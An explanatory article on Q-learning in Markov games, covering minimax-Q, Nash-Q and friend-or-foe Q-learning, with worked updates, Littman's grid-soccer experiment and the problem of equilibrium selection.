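# Minimax-Q, Nash-Q and friend-or-foe Q-learning: Q-learning in Markov games and what it assumes about the opponent

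## Why is ordinary Q-learning not enough when other agents are learning too?

Minimax-Q, Nash-Q and friend-or-foe Q-learning are algorithms for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. All three extend Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989 for a single agent in an environment with fixed rules. They are for settings where several agents act at the same time and each agent's reward depends on what the others do, such as a two-player game, a team of robots, or an attacker and a defender on a computer network. Michael Littman published minimax-Q in 1994 and friend-or-foe Q-learning in 2001. Junling Hu and Michael Wellman published Nash-Q in 1998 and a fuller version in 2003.

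Q-learning rates an action by its immediate reward plus the value of the best action available afterwards. When other agents also affect what happens, the value of that later action depends on their choices too, so a learner has to assume something about those choices, and the three algorithms make different assumptions.

### Q-learning with one agent

The usual model for a single agent is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means here. The agent wants a policy, a rule for choosing actions in each state, that maximizes the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and the discount factor γ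 is at least 0 and less than 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now counts for 0.729. In *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the 1994 paper that introduced minimax-Q, Littman also interprets γ as the probability that the game continues after the current move.

The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward for taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. An agent that knew all the Q-values would simply take the action with the highest one. Q-learning starts from guesses and corrects one of them after each step. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′. Then

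Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and α is the learning rate, the weight that the new evidence gets. Say the old estimate is 2, the reward is 1, and the two actions in the next state have estimates 4 and 3. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the new evidence is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, and the estimate moves from 2 to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 2.26.

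This update does not need the transition function, because the environment produces each next state with the right frequency. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, names this as a main difference from dynamic programming, the older family of methods, which solves the same equations but requires the transitions and rewards to be specified beforehand. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks at a suitable rate, the estimates converge to the true Q-values. This guarantee applies to an environment whose rules stay the same.

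### What a second learner breaks

Rock, paper, scissors is enough to show the trouble. The table gives the payoff to the learner, who picks the row.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

If the learner considers only the current round (γ = 0), the Q-value of an action is its average payoff. At first, the opponent plays scissors 60% of the time and rock and paper 20% each. Rock then earns 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 on average, scissors earns 0 and paper earns −0.4. The Q-learner learns these values and settles on rock, which is the best choice against that opponent.

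If the opponent is learning too, it meets a stream of rocks and switches to paper. Rock then loses every round, and with α = 0.1 the learner's estimate for it falls from 0.4 to 0.26, 0.13, 0.02 and then −0.08. After four losses scissors looks better, so the learner switches to scissors, which gives the opponent a reason to switch to rock. The rules of the game have not changed, but the same action in the same state earned 0.4 earlier and earns −1 now, so the learner's old experience misleads it. Bowling and Veloso (2000), in *An Analysis of Stochastic Game Theory for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, call such environments inherently non-stationary, since the other agents are free to change their behaviour as they learn. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, still list non-stationarity among the field's main challenges.

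Ordinary Q-learning also looks only for deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. This loses nothing in an MDP, because every MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic, but it can be a fault in a game, even if everybody has stopped learning. In rock, paper, scissors, any deterministic policy loses every round to an opponent who has noticed it. Littman tested this in a small grid version of soccer. He trained two policies with ordinary Q-learning, froze them, and then trained a new challenger against each. The frozen policies won none of their games against these challengers. Littman attributed this largely to determinism, because every deterministic attack in this soccer game has a perfect defence.

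With several agents, even the goal becomes unclear. "Maximise your own reward" is enough to define it in an MDP, but here the reward of a policy also depends on the other agents' policies. In *Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research* (2021), a post from the UoE Agents research group at the University of Edinburgh, Stefano Albrecht criticises many research papers for leaving the goal undefined in this way, because nobody can check whether a policy has reached its goal without knowing the other agents' policies. Game theory supplies the missing definitions of the goal.

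### Matrix games and what it means to play well

In a matrix game, all agents act at the same time, each picking one action, and then the game ends. Their actions together form a joint action, which determines each agent's payoff. In a zero-sum game, such as rock, paper, scissors, the payoffs always add up to zero, so with two agents, one's gain is the other's loss. A general-sum game puts no restriction on the payoffs.

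A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over an agent's actions, such as one third each on rock, paper and scissors. A best response is a strategy that does as well as possible against the other agents' given strategies. Rock was the best response to the opponent with the scissors habit. If the opponent plays all three actions equally often, every strategy earns 0 on average, so every strategy is a best response.

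The maximin value is the most an agent can guarantee itself in expectation whatever the others do. Take this zero-sum game, again with payoffs to the row player:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2 | −1 |
| **Down** | −1 | 1 |

Either row on its own guarantees only −1. If the row player instead plays Up with probability p, it earns an average of 3p − 1 against Left and 1 − 2p against Right. The smaller of these is largest when they are equal, at p = 0.4, where the row player earns 0.2 against either column. The column player can hold the row player to 0.2 by playing Left with probability 0.4. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in every finite two-player zero-sum game, the most the row player can guarantee equals the least the column player can hold it to. This common value is the minimax value of the game. For rock, paper, scissors it is 0, and the strategy that guarantees it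 is to play each action with probability one third.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) illustrates this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a general-sum game. If both agents cooperate, each gets −1, and if both defect, each gets −3. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −5. An agent gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect, although each would get more if both cooperated.

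John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game of this kind has at least one equilibrium, possibly a mixed one. Some games have several. In a coordination game from the same textbook, two agents each choose A or B and get 10 apiece if they match and 0 if they do not. Both choosing A is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing B. Each tossing a fair coin is a third, but it yields only 5 apiece on average. The maximin value is also 5, since an agent that tosses a coin matches half the time whatever the other agent does. An agent's expected payoff in this game therefore depends on which equilibrium the agents play, whereas in a two-player zero-sum game every equilibrium gives an agent its maximin value.

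### Markov games

A matrix game has no future and an MDP has no other agents. A Markov game, which game theorists call a stochastic game, has both. It consists of

- agents 1, …, n and a set of states S;
- for each agent i, a set of actions Aᵢ;
- a transition function T(s, a₁, …, aₙ, s′), the probability that the next state is s′ when the agents take the joint action (a₁, …, aₙ) in state s;
- for each agent i, a reward function Rᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ);
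- a discount factor γ.

In each round, all agents see the current state and choose their actions at the same time. They then receive their rewards and see what the others did, and the game moves to the next state. Each agent tries to maximise its own expected discounted reward. A policy in a Markov game may be random, so it assigns a mixed strategy to each state.

Albrecht and colleagues give the example of robots that collect items on a grid. The state consists of the robots' positions and the remaining items, and each robot can move, collect or wait. The robots' interests coincide if they all get +1 whenever any item is collected, but the game becomes general-sum, on the same grid and with the same moves, if only the robots that took part in collecting the item get +1.

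MDPs and matrix games are both special cases of Markov games. A Markov game is an MDP if it has only one agent, or if every other agent follows a fixed policy that depends only on the state. That is why Q-learning did well while the opponent kept its scissors habit. A Markov game with one state is a matrix game that the agents play repeatedly.

### The update that the algorithms share

Littman extended Q-learning to Markov games by storing a value for each joint action in a state, rather than for each of the learner's own actions. Qᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ) is agent i's estimated discounted reward when the agents take that joint action in state s and then follow the assumed play. The values for each state form the payoff table of a matrix game, called the stage game at that state. These payoffs include future rewards, so at γ = 0.9, a joint action that gives no immediate reward but leads with certainty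 to a state worth 10 has a payoff of 9.

The larger table removes part of the non-stationarity. "Rock against paper" pays −1 whether the opponent plays paper rarely or always, so a change in its habits no longer corrupts that reward. The value of the next state is still open. A single agent can take the maximum there because it alone decides what happens. With several agents nobody can pick the best cell of the table, as each controls only its own part of the joint action. The learner needs some rule that turns the stage game at s′ into one number for each agent. This rule is the solution operator, written Valᵢ, and with it the update becomes

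Qᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ) ← (1 − α) Qᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ) + α [ rᵢ + γ · Valᵢ(Q(s′)) ]

Q(s′) stands for the stage-game payoffs of all the agents, because some operators require the other agents' payoffs as well as the learner's own. An agent often does not have the other agents' payoffs.

With one agent and the maximum as the operator, the formula reduces to ordinary Q-learning. Minimax-Q uses the minimax value, Nash-Q uses the value of a Nash equilibrium, and friend-or-foe Q-learning uses a friend value or a foe value. The rest of the formula is the same in each case.

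The choice of operator immediately affects what the agent learns from the same experience. Suppose the earlier numbers still apply (old estimate 2, reward 1, α = 0.1, γ = 0.9) and the stage game at the next state is the coordination game. If the operator returns 10, the new evidence is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 and the estimate rises to 2.8. If it returns 5, the new evidence is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 and the estimate rises to 2.35. The results differ only because the operators rest on different assumptions about play in the next state. If an assumption is wrong, the resulting error spreads back into the values of earlier states.

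### Shapley's games and Littman's rediscovery

The model is older than Q-learning and older than the MDP. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, described two players with opposite interests who move among a finite number of positions. In each position both choose an action, one pays the other, and the game either stops or goes on to another position, with probabilities that depend on the two actions. The chance of stopping does the work of a discount factor. As Attia and Oliu-Barton (2019), in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, recount, Shapley proved that each position has a definite value and that both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current position. The values are the only solution of

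v(s) = val [ r(s, a, o) + γ · Σ T(s, a, o, s′) v(s′) ]

where a and o are the two players' actions, the sum runs over the next states s′, and val is the minimax value of the matrix game in the brackets. If the Up–Down game above repeats with γ = 0.9, the equation reads v = 0.2 + 0.9v, and so v = 2. This is the same calculation as in the shared update with the minimax value as its operator, except that Shapley took the payoffs and transition probabilities as known, and a learner has only samples of them.

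In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* (2019), Littman recalls that he started from a video game called "sumo", designed by his mentor David Ackley. Q-learning could not produce a good strategy for it, because a player needs some random behaviour to fake out the opponent. Littman did not yet know in 1994 that his model was better known as a stochastic game, or that value iteration, the standard method for computing optimal policies in MDPs, had a convergence proof for this more general model in 1953, four years before MDPs appeared. He had thought of Markov games as a generalisation of MDPs, but the retrospective describes MDPs as a restriction of Markov games.

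## How does minimax-Q learn to play against an opponent with opposite interests?

Littman designed minimax-Q for two-player zero-sum Markov games, where a single number r describes both agents' rewards. The learner tries to maximize r and the opponent tries to minimize it. Minimax-Q is the shared update with the minimax value as its solution operator.

### The algorithm step by step

The learner keeps three tables. Q(s, a, o) is the estimated value of playing action a in state s while the opponent plays o. V(s) is the estimated value of the state itself, and π(s, a) is the probability with which the learner currently plays a there. The algorithm runs as follows:

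1. Set every Q(s, a, o) and every V(s) to 1, make all actions equally likely in π, and set the learning rate α to 1.
2. In the current state s, pick an action uniformly at random with probability ε. Otherwise draw one from π(s, ·).
3. Observe the opponent's action o, the reward r and the next state s′, and update Q(s, a, o) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a, o) + α [ r + γ V(s′) ].
4. Solve the stage game at s with its new Q-values. Store the maximin strategy as π(s, ·) and the payoff that it guarantees as V(s).
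5. Multiply α by a constant slightly below 1 and return to step 2.

Step 3 changes only the stage game at s, so step 4 solves only that game. The stored V(s′) is therefore always up to date when step 3 uses it.

The learner must see the opponent's action to know which cell of the table to update. It does not need a second table for the opponent's payoffs, because these are its own payoffs with the sign reversed.

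The random choices in step 2 ensure that the learner keeps trying actions that π currently avoids. However, the cell Q(s, a, o) changes only when the opponent plays o, which the learner cannot force. The convergence proof, which Littman worked out with Csaba Szepesvári after the 1994 paper, assumes that every joint action keeps occurring in every state.

### The linear program

Step 4 looks for the mixed strategy with the best worst case. In a 2×2 game this takes a line of algebra, but with more actions the learner uses linear programming, a standard technique for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. The variables are the probabilities π(a), one for each of the learner's actions, and a number v, the payoff that the strategy guarantees. The program for state s is

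maximise v

subject to

- Σₐ π(a) Q(s, a, o) ≥ v for every opponent action o,
- Σₐ π(a) = 1,
- π(a) ≥ 0 for every action a.

The sum in the first line of constraints is the learner's expected payoff when the opponent plays o. Each constraint requires the learner's strategy to earn at least v against one opponent action, and the program finds the largest v for which some strategy meets every constraint. The opponent's mixed strategies need no constraints of their own, because the payoff against a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the payoffs against single actions and so cannot be lower than the lowest of them.

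For rock, paper, scissors the payoff constraints are

- π(paper) − π(scissors) ≥ v (against rock),
- π(scissors) − π(rock) ≥ v (against paper),
- π(rock) − π(paper) ≥ v (against scissors).

The left-hand sides add up to 0, so 3v cannot exceed 0 and the largest possible v is 0. At v = 0, the constraints require paper to be at least as likely as scissors, scissors at least as likely as rock, and rock at least as likely as paper, so each probability must be one third.

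*Value Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Lagoudakis and Parr, 2013) describes this program as a generalisation of the maximum in Q-learning. If the opponent has only one action, the program has only one payoff constraint and puts all the probability on the learner's best action.

### One update by hand

Suppose the learner has just received a reward of 1 and arrived in a state with these Q-values, where the learner picks the row:

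| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 4 | 0 |
| **Down** | 1 | 3 |

If the learner plays Up with probability p, it earns 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p against Left and 3(1 − p) = 3 − 3p against Right. The guaranteed payoff v cannot be more than either of these amounts. Adding the two constraints gives 2v ≤ 4, so v is at most 2, and the learner reaches 2 at p = 1/3.

Suppose the old estimate for the joint action just played is 2, the reward is 1, and the next state's value is 2, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. The update target is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so the new estimate is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 2.4.

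With a plain maximum over the table, the learner would value the next state at 4. The new evidence would be 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 and the new estimate 3.3. This is too high, because the learner reaches the cell worth 4 only if it plays Up while the opponent plays Left, and the opponent loses 4 there. If the learner played Up every time, the opponent would switch to Right and the learner would get nothing. The opponent can hold the learner to 2 by tossing a coin between Left and Right, which makes Up and Down both average 2. If the Q-values in the next state stayed the same, further updates would move the estimate towards 4.6 instead of the correct 2.8.

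The strategy with p = 1/3 earns 2 against both Left and Right, so the learner gains nothing extra here if its opponent is weak.

### Why turn-taking games need no linear program

The learner randomises so that the opponent cannot anticipate its move. In a game with alternating turns, the opponent sees the move before replying, so there is nothing to hide. Suppose that in the state above the learner moves first. After Up the opponent replies Right, and the learner gets 0. After Down it replies Left, and the learner gets 1. A learner that mixes the two gets something between 0 and 1, which is no better than playing Down every time. The value of the state is now

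V(s) = maxₐ minₒ Q(s, a, o) = 1

and a program can find it by scanning the table. *Finite-Time Analysis of Minimax Q-Learning for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2023) uses this version of the update for alternating games. In a game with simultaneous moves the same shortcut would be too pessimistic, since it would value the state at 1 when the learner can guarantee 2.

Anderson, Darken and Hespanha (2025), in *Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning*, study games in which only one player can act in each state, but the same player may act several times in a row. One motivating example is network security, where an attacker may control some states, such as those in which a machine is vulnerable, and a defender can publish patches at certain times. Each Q-value is from the viewpoint of the player whose turn it is, and the update uses an ordinary maximum. If the same player moves again, the learner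 adds the maximum to the reward. If the turn passes to the other player, it subtracts the maximum, because a state worth 3 to the opponent is worth −3 to the learner.

Littman conceded that solving a linear program in the innermost loop of a learning algorithm is a burden, but pointed out that turn-based games such as checkers, backgammon and Go do not require it. Most applications of reinforcement learning to zero-sum games then involved games of this kind. He tested minimax-Q on a game with simultaneous moves, where it matters that players can randomize their moves.

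### The soccer experiment

The game takes place on a grid of four rows and five columns, with a goal at either end. Two players stand on different squares, and one has the ball. In each round, both players choose to stand still or move north, south, east or west, and their moves take effect in random order. A player who tries to enter the other's square stays put, and the ball goes to the player who was standing there. A good defender therefore stands where the attacker wants to go. A goal is worth 1 point to the scorer and −1 to the other player. After a goal, the players return to their starting squares, and one of them gets the ball at random. The discount factor is 0.9.

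In one position that Littman describes, a defender can forever block an attacker that always makes the same choice. The attacker can guarantee an opening only by choosing randomly between standing still and moving south.

Littman trained four policies for one million steps each. One minimax-Q learner played against an opponent that moved at random, and another played against a second minimax-Q learner with its own tables. Similarly, one ordinary Q-learner played against the random opponent, and another played against a second Q-learner. All four chose a random action 20% of the time, and the learning rate fell from 1 to 0.01 during training.

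He then froze the policies and tested each against three opponents: the random player, a hand-built player with simple deterministic rules for scoring and blocking, and a challenger that had learned, by Q-learning, to beat that particular policy. Q-learning suits this job because, as *Deep SOR Minimax Q-learning for Two-player Zero-sum Game* (2025) notes, a frozen opponent turns the game into an MDP.

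The table shows the percentage of completed games that each policy won and, in brackets, the number of games completed in 100,000 steps. To imitate the discount factor, Littman declared a draw with probability 0.1 at every step. That alone would produce about 10,000 draws, so the completed games must be the ones that ended in a goal.

| Opponent | Minimax-Q, trained against random | Minimax-Q, trained against minimax-Q | Q-learning, trained against random | Q-learning, trained against Q-learning |
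|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 99.3% (6,500) | 99.3% (7,200) | 99.4% (11,300) | 99.5% (8,600) |
| Hand-built | 48.1% (4,300) | 53.7% (5,300) | 26.1% (14,300) | 76.3% (3,300) |
| Own challenger | 35.0% (4,300) | 37.5% (4,400) | 0.0% (5,500) | 0.0% (1,200) |

The policies had similar win rates against the random player, and the hand-built player also won 99.5% of its games against it. They differed more in how quickly they finished games against this opponent. The Q-learner trained with a random partner completed 11,300 games, and the minimax-Q learner with the same training completed 6,500. The Q-learner had specialised in beating random play, whereas the minimax-Q learner chose its moves as if it faced an ideal opponent.

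Against the hand-built player, both minimax-Q policies won about half their games, while one Q-learner won 76.3% and the other only 26.1%. Albrecht and colleagues attribute the 76.3% to the policy exploiting weaknesses in the hand-built player, but it had never met this player in training, so it could not have learned those weaknesses. Littman examined the policy and put the result down to luck, because the Q-learner had happened to settle on a defence that was perfect against this opponent. The goal counts fit his account. The policy scored about 2,500 goals in the 100,000 steps, fewer than the roughly 2,850 scored by the minimax-Q policy trained in self-play, but it conceded only about 780, compared with about 2,450. Littman thought that a slightly different hand-built player could have reversed the two Q-learners' results.

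He was still somewhat surprised by how well Q-learning did in self-play. The theory doesn't justify self-play, and two such learners can lock up, meaning both stop improving because neither can gain by a small change. But other researchers, including Gerald Tesauro in backgammon, had reported great success with it.

### Why the minimax-Q policies still lost to their challengers

The soccer game treats both players alike, and chance decides who starts with the ball, so its minimax value is 0. A player with a maximin strategy scores on average at least as often as it concedes against any opponent, and should win at least half of the completed games. The minimax-Q policies won 35.0% and 37.5% against their challengers. Each test had more than 4,000 games, so chance cannot explain a gap this large. The challengers had found real weaknesses, so the policies had not yet reached the maximin strategy.

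The results against the hand-built player support the same conclusion. Once minimax-Q has converged, its training opponent should not matter, because the final Q-values do not depend on how often the opponent chose each action. Yet the policy trained by self-play did better than the one trained against random moves, both against the hand-built player and when each policy faced its own challenger.

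The size of the Q-table suggests why a million steps may have been too few. The players can occupy 20 × 19 pairs of squares and either can have the ball, which makes 760 states. With 25 joint actions in each state, the learner has 19,000 Q-values to estimate and on average about 53 updates for each. The distribution of updates is very uneven. Lagoudakis and Parr observe that good players who start in the band between the two goals never leave it, so the rest of the board is useless to them. A random opponent wanders all over the board, so much of the learner's experience concerns positions that never come up in good play. Littman explains that self-play gave a better result because a strong opponent keeps the training in the states that matter.

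Ishibashi, Abe and Iwasaki (2025), in *Approximate State Abstraction for Markov Games*, ran minimax-Q on the 4×5 game again, also for a million steps and with the learning rate falling from 1 to 0.01. They measured the duality gap, which is the total the two players could gain by switching to best responses, taken at the state where that total is largest. It is 0 only at an equilibrium. Like Littman, they used Q-learning to estimate the best responses. The gap fell to about zero, so a million steps can be enough. It may have helped that their Q-values started at 0, the true value of an even position, whereas Littman's started at 1.

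Neither Q-learner won a game against its challenger, but the one trained in self-play did about as well as the minimax-Q policies on goal difference, which is closer to what the players were trying to maximise. It lost all 1,200 of its completed games, so it finished 1,200 goals behind. The minimax-Q policies won some games but played many more, and they finished about 1,290 and 1,100 goals behind. The self-play Q-learner defended well, but a prepared opponent could stop all its attacks. The Q-learner trained against random moves neither defended well nor had an attack that could beat a prepared opponent, and it finished 5,500 goals behind. The experiment is better evidence against deterministic attacks than for minimax-Q as the safer choice overall after this amount of training.

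### Can a devious opponent lead the learner astray?

Littman argued that an opponent can trick an agent that never stops learning, by playing so as to teach it a bad policy and then exploiting that policy. He was answering the objection that such an agent does not need a fixed maximin strategy because it can adjust whenever an opponent starts to beat it, which he accepted up to a point. A fixed maximin strategy cannot be manipulated in this way. Even an opponent that knows all the strategy's probabilities in advance cannot push the learner's expected payoff below the guaranteed value, as long as it cannot predict the individual random draws.

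Littman left it to future research to identify such an opponent for a Q-learner. Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin (2024), in *Strategizing against Q-learners*, constructed one for ordinary Q-learning in repeated matrix games. Their strategic player knows the payoffs and the learning rule and sees every action, so it can keep an exact copy of the learner's Q-values. These values determine how likely the learner is to take each action next, and they change in a known way after each round. The strategic player therefore faces an MDP whose state is the learner's Q-values, and it can plan how to steer them. The researchers made this MDP finite by dividing the range of each Q-value into 100 intervals, and solved it by dynamic programming. In a randomly generated zero-sum game with four actions for each player, the strategic player received an average discounted payoff of 0.5340 when it planned this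 way and 0.4465 when it used Q-learning itself.

The researchers deliberately gave this opponent far more knowledge than most real ones would have, because they wanted a benchmark for how much a player could extract. A learner that keeps adapting may also recover. In the textbook section *12.10 Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Poole and Mackworth describe the same trick of playing badly at first and changing strategy later, and add that the victim can then learn from the improved opponent. Some critics of the soccer experiment therefore asked why Littman had frozen his policies before testing them. In the 2019 retrospective, Littman called the separation between training and testing awkward, but he thought both approaches had their place and that it was still reasonable to want a learning algorithm to produce a good policy that no longer has to learn.

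The protection covers only the finished strategy. While minimax-Q is still learning, an opponent cannot distort the value of a joint action by playing it more or less often, but it can withhold experience. Suppose that in the Up–Down game above all Q-values started at 5, and that the opponent never plays Right during training. The learner finds out that Left yields 4 or 1, while both cells under Right remain at 5:

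| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 4 | 5 |
| **Down** | 1 | 5 |

The linear program's solution is now to play Up every time, with a supposed guarantee of 4. If the learner stops training at this point, the opponent can play Right and hold it to 0, although the true maximin strategy would have secured 2. The retrospective acknowledges that an opponent in a zero-sum game has no reason to be helpful, and that minimax-Q may see so little of the state space that it plays extremely poorly when tested.

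Anderson and colleagues found the same danger in large turn-taking games, where training has to stop long before the learner has seen every state. The final Q-values can then overstate the payoff that the policy guarantees. They partly remedy this by choosing training samples with a known set of opponent policies in mind, so that the payoff given by the Q-values holds at least against those opponents.

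## How does Nash-Q extend the idea to games that are not zero-sum?

Minimax-Q assumes that the other agent is an adversary, which can be too pessimistic when the two agents' interests overlap. In the coordination game that gives each agent a reward of 10 for a match, a minimax-Q learner expects its partner to try to avoid matching, so it values the game at 5. *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Hu and Wellman, 2003) instead assumes that all agents play a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. Each agent then expects the others to pursue their own rewards rather than to harm it. In a two-player zero-sum game, the Nash equilibrium value equals the minimax value.

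### The algorithm step by step

An equilibrium depends on everybody's payoffs. Minimax-Q can make do with one table, but in a general-sum game one agent's rewards reveal nothing certain about another's. A Nash-Q agent therefore keeps a separate Q-table for every agent, including itself, and has to see all the rewards to fill them in. It proceeds as follows:

1. Set every entry in every table to the same value, such as 0.
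2. In the current state s, choose an action, sometimes at random, so that every joint action keeps occurring.
3. Observe the joint action (a₁, …, aₙ), the rewards r₁, …, rₙ of all the agents, and the next state s′.
4. Take the stage game at s′ from the current tables and find a Nash equilibrium of it.
5. For each agent j, compute Nashⱼ(Q(s′)), the payoff that j expects in this equilibrium, and update Qⱼ(s, a₁, …, aₙ) ← (1 − α) Qⱼ(s, a₁, …, aₙ) + α [ rⱼ + γ · Nashⱼ(Q(s′)) ].
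6. Continue from s′.

Two agents keep four tables in all, since each keeps one for itself and one for the other. Zehfroosh and Tanner (2020) point out in *PAC Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for General-Sum Markov Games* that agents running the same algorithm on the same observations arrive at identical estimates. The two copies of each table then match without communication, provided that the agents also start from the same values and choose the same equilibrium in step 4.

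Suppose the next state has this stage game, where each cell gives the row agent's payoff first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 3, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **Down** | 1, 2 | 2, 0 |

No single cell is an equilibrium, because in each cell one agent would gain by switching actions. In a mixed equilibrium, both of an agent's actions must have the same expected payoff, or it would drop the worse one. If the row agent plays Up with probability p, the column agent gets 2 − p from Left and 2p from Right, which are equal at p = 2/3. If the column agent plays Left with probability q, the row agent gets 3q from Up and 2 − q from Down, which are equal at q = 1/2. At this equilibrium, the expected payoff is 1.5 for the row agent and 4/3 for the column agent.

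Suppose the last joint action gave a reward of 1 to the row agent and 0 to the column agent, both old estimates are 2, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. The row agent's target is 1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 2.35, and its estimate rises to 2.175. The column agent's target is 0 + 0.9 × 4/3 = 1.2, and its estimate falls to 1.6. Each agent performs both updates.

Minimax-Q would also back up 1.5 for the row agent here, but it would recommend a different strategy. The maximin strategy plays Up with probability 1/4 and earns 1.5 against either column. The equilibrium strategy plays Up with probability 2/3, which depends only on the column agent's payoffs. This strategy earns 2.33 against Left but only 0.67 against Right, so the row agent gets 1.5 only if the column agent plays Left and Right with equal probability.

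### Finding an equilibrium with Lemke–Howson

The linear program from minimax-Q cannot do step 4, because the two agents no longer maximise and minimise the same quantity. For two agents, the classic method is an algorithm that Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson published in 1964. In an equilibrium, every action is either unused or a best response to the other agent's strategy. The algorithm follows a path of strategies that meet this condition for every action except possibly one, and it stops when that action meets the condition too.

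In the game above, a path that begins with Up runs as follows:

1. The row agent plays Up. The column agent's best response is Right, so it plays Right.
2. The row agent's best response to Right is Down. It shifts probability from Up to Down until Left becomes as good as Right for the column agent, which happens when Up is down to 2/3.
3. The column agent shifts probability from Right to Left until Up becomes as good as Down for the row agent, which happens when each column has probability 1/2.
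4. All four actions are now best responses, so the algorithm has found the equilibrium.

Larger games use the same kind of steps. Each step adds an action to an agent's mix, or removes one, until another condition becomes tight. The path cannot revisit a point, and there are only finitely many points, so it must end at an equilibrium.

The exception is a degenerate game, in which ties leave more than one way to continue. Medhin, Papanicolaou and Zrida (2023), in *Partial-Information Q-Learning for General Two-Player Stochastic Games*, warn that Lemke–Howson may then fail with an error, and that calling it at every learning step can be slow. If Nash-Q's tables start at 0, ties occur immediately because every action is a best response to every strategy, so an implementation needs a rule for breaking them. With three or more agents, the equations involve products of several agents' probabilities,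 and Lemke–Howson no longer applies.

### Which equilibrium should the agents choose?

Lemke–Howson returns one equilibrium, and a game may have others. Consider this stage game, in which both agents want to match but disagree about where:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

The game has one equilibrium where both agents play A, with payoffs (2, 1), and another where both play B, with payoffs (1, 2). In a third, mixed equilibrium, each agent plays its favourite action with probability 2/3, so they match only 4/9 of the time and each expects a payoff of 2/3. The Lemke–Howson algorithm reaches A–A if it starts from action A and B–B if it starts from B, and none of the standard starting points leads to the mixed equilibrium. A programmer who fixes the starting action therefore also selects the equilibrium, even without intending to.

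The next table shows what happens when the two agents select the same equilibrium and when they select different ones. Its third column gives the value each agent backs up for itself.

| Row agent selects | Column agent selects | Values backed up | Actual payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–A | A–A | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| B–B | B–B | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Mixed | Mixed | 2/3, 2/3 | 2/3, 2/3 |
| A–A | B–B | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
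| B–B | A–A | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

If each agent selects the equilibrium it prefers, the row agent plays A and the column agent plays B, so both get nothing, but both back up a value of 2. With γ = 0.9 and no immediate reward, each agent values a joint action that leads to this state at 1.8, and would turn down a safe payoff of 1 to get there. More experience does not correct this overestimate. Both agents soon learn that the cell A–B is worth 0, but each backs up the value of its selected equilibrium, which does not include that cell. Their copies of the tables also come to differ, because the row agent backs up 1 for the column agent while the column agent backs up 2 for itself. Rawat names such mismatched selections as a cause of divergence in Nash-Q.

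Minimax-Q does not have this problem because all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game have the same value, and if the two agents play their parts of different equilibria, the result is still an equilibrium. Neither property is guaranteed in general-sum games.

The obvious remedy is for all agents to use the same selection rule. Kearns, Mansour and Singh (2000) studied this in *Fast Planning in Stochastic Games* for agents who know the transitions and rewards. They call any rule that picks one equilibrium from each matrix game a Nash selection function. If the game lasts a fixed number of rounds, the agents can apply the function to the last round, add the resulting values to the payoffs of the round before, and work backwards. The resulting strategies form an equilibrium of the whole game whichever function the agents use, though different functions may produce different equilibria. In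 games without a fixed end, this procedure may not converge, even if all agents use the same function.

A learner has only estimates of the payoffs, and small errors in them can change which equilibrium a rule picks. Suppose the rule in the A–B game is to pick the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. A–A and B–B both total 3, so an error of 0.01 in one cell determines which is picked, and the row agent's value changes between 2 and 1. Picking the equilibrium that is best for the worse-off agent does not break the tie either, because that agent gets 1 in both. If the two agents' tables differ by even that much, they can select different equilibria using the same rule.

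One safeguard is to check the strategies after learning. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, do this for Nash-Q and several other algorithms in games with a limited number of steps. They hold the learned strategies fixed, estimate how much an agent could gain if it alone changed its strategy, and train once more if the gain is too large.

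### The grid-game experiments

Hu and Wellman tested Nash-Q on two grid games, each with two agents that start in the bottom corners of a three-by-three board. In each round, both agents try to move one square. If they try to enter the same square, they bounce back and receive a small penalty. The game ends as soon as an agent reaches its goal, and if both arrive in the same round, both get the full reward. An agent therefore has to reach its goal quickly and avoid collisions, but it gains nothing from the other's failure.

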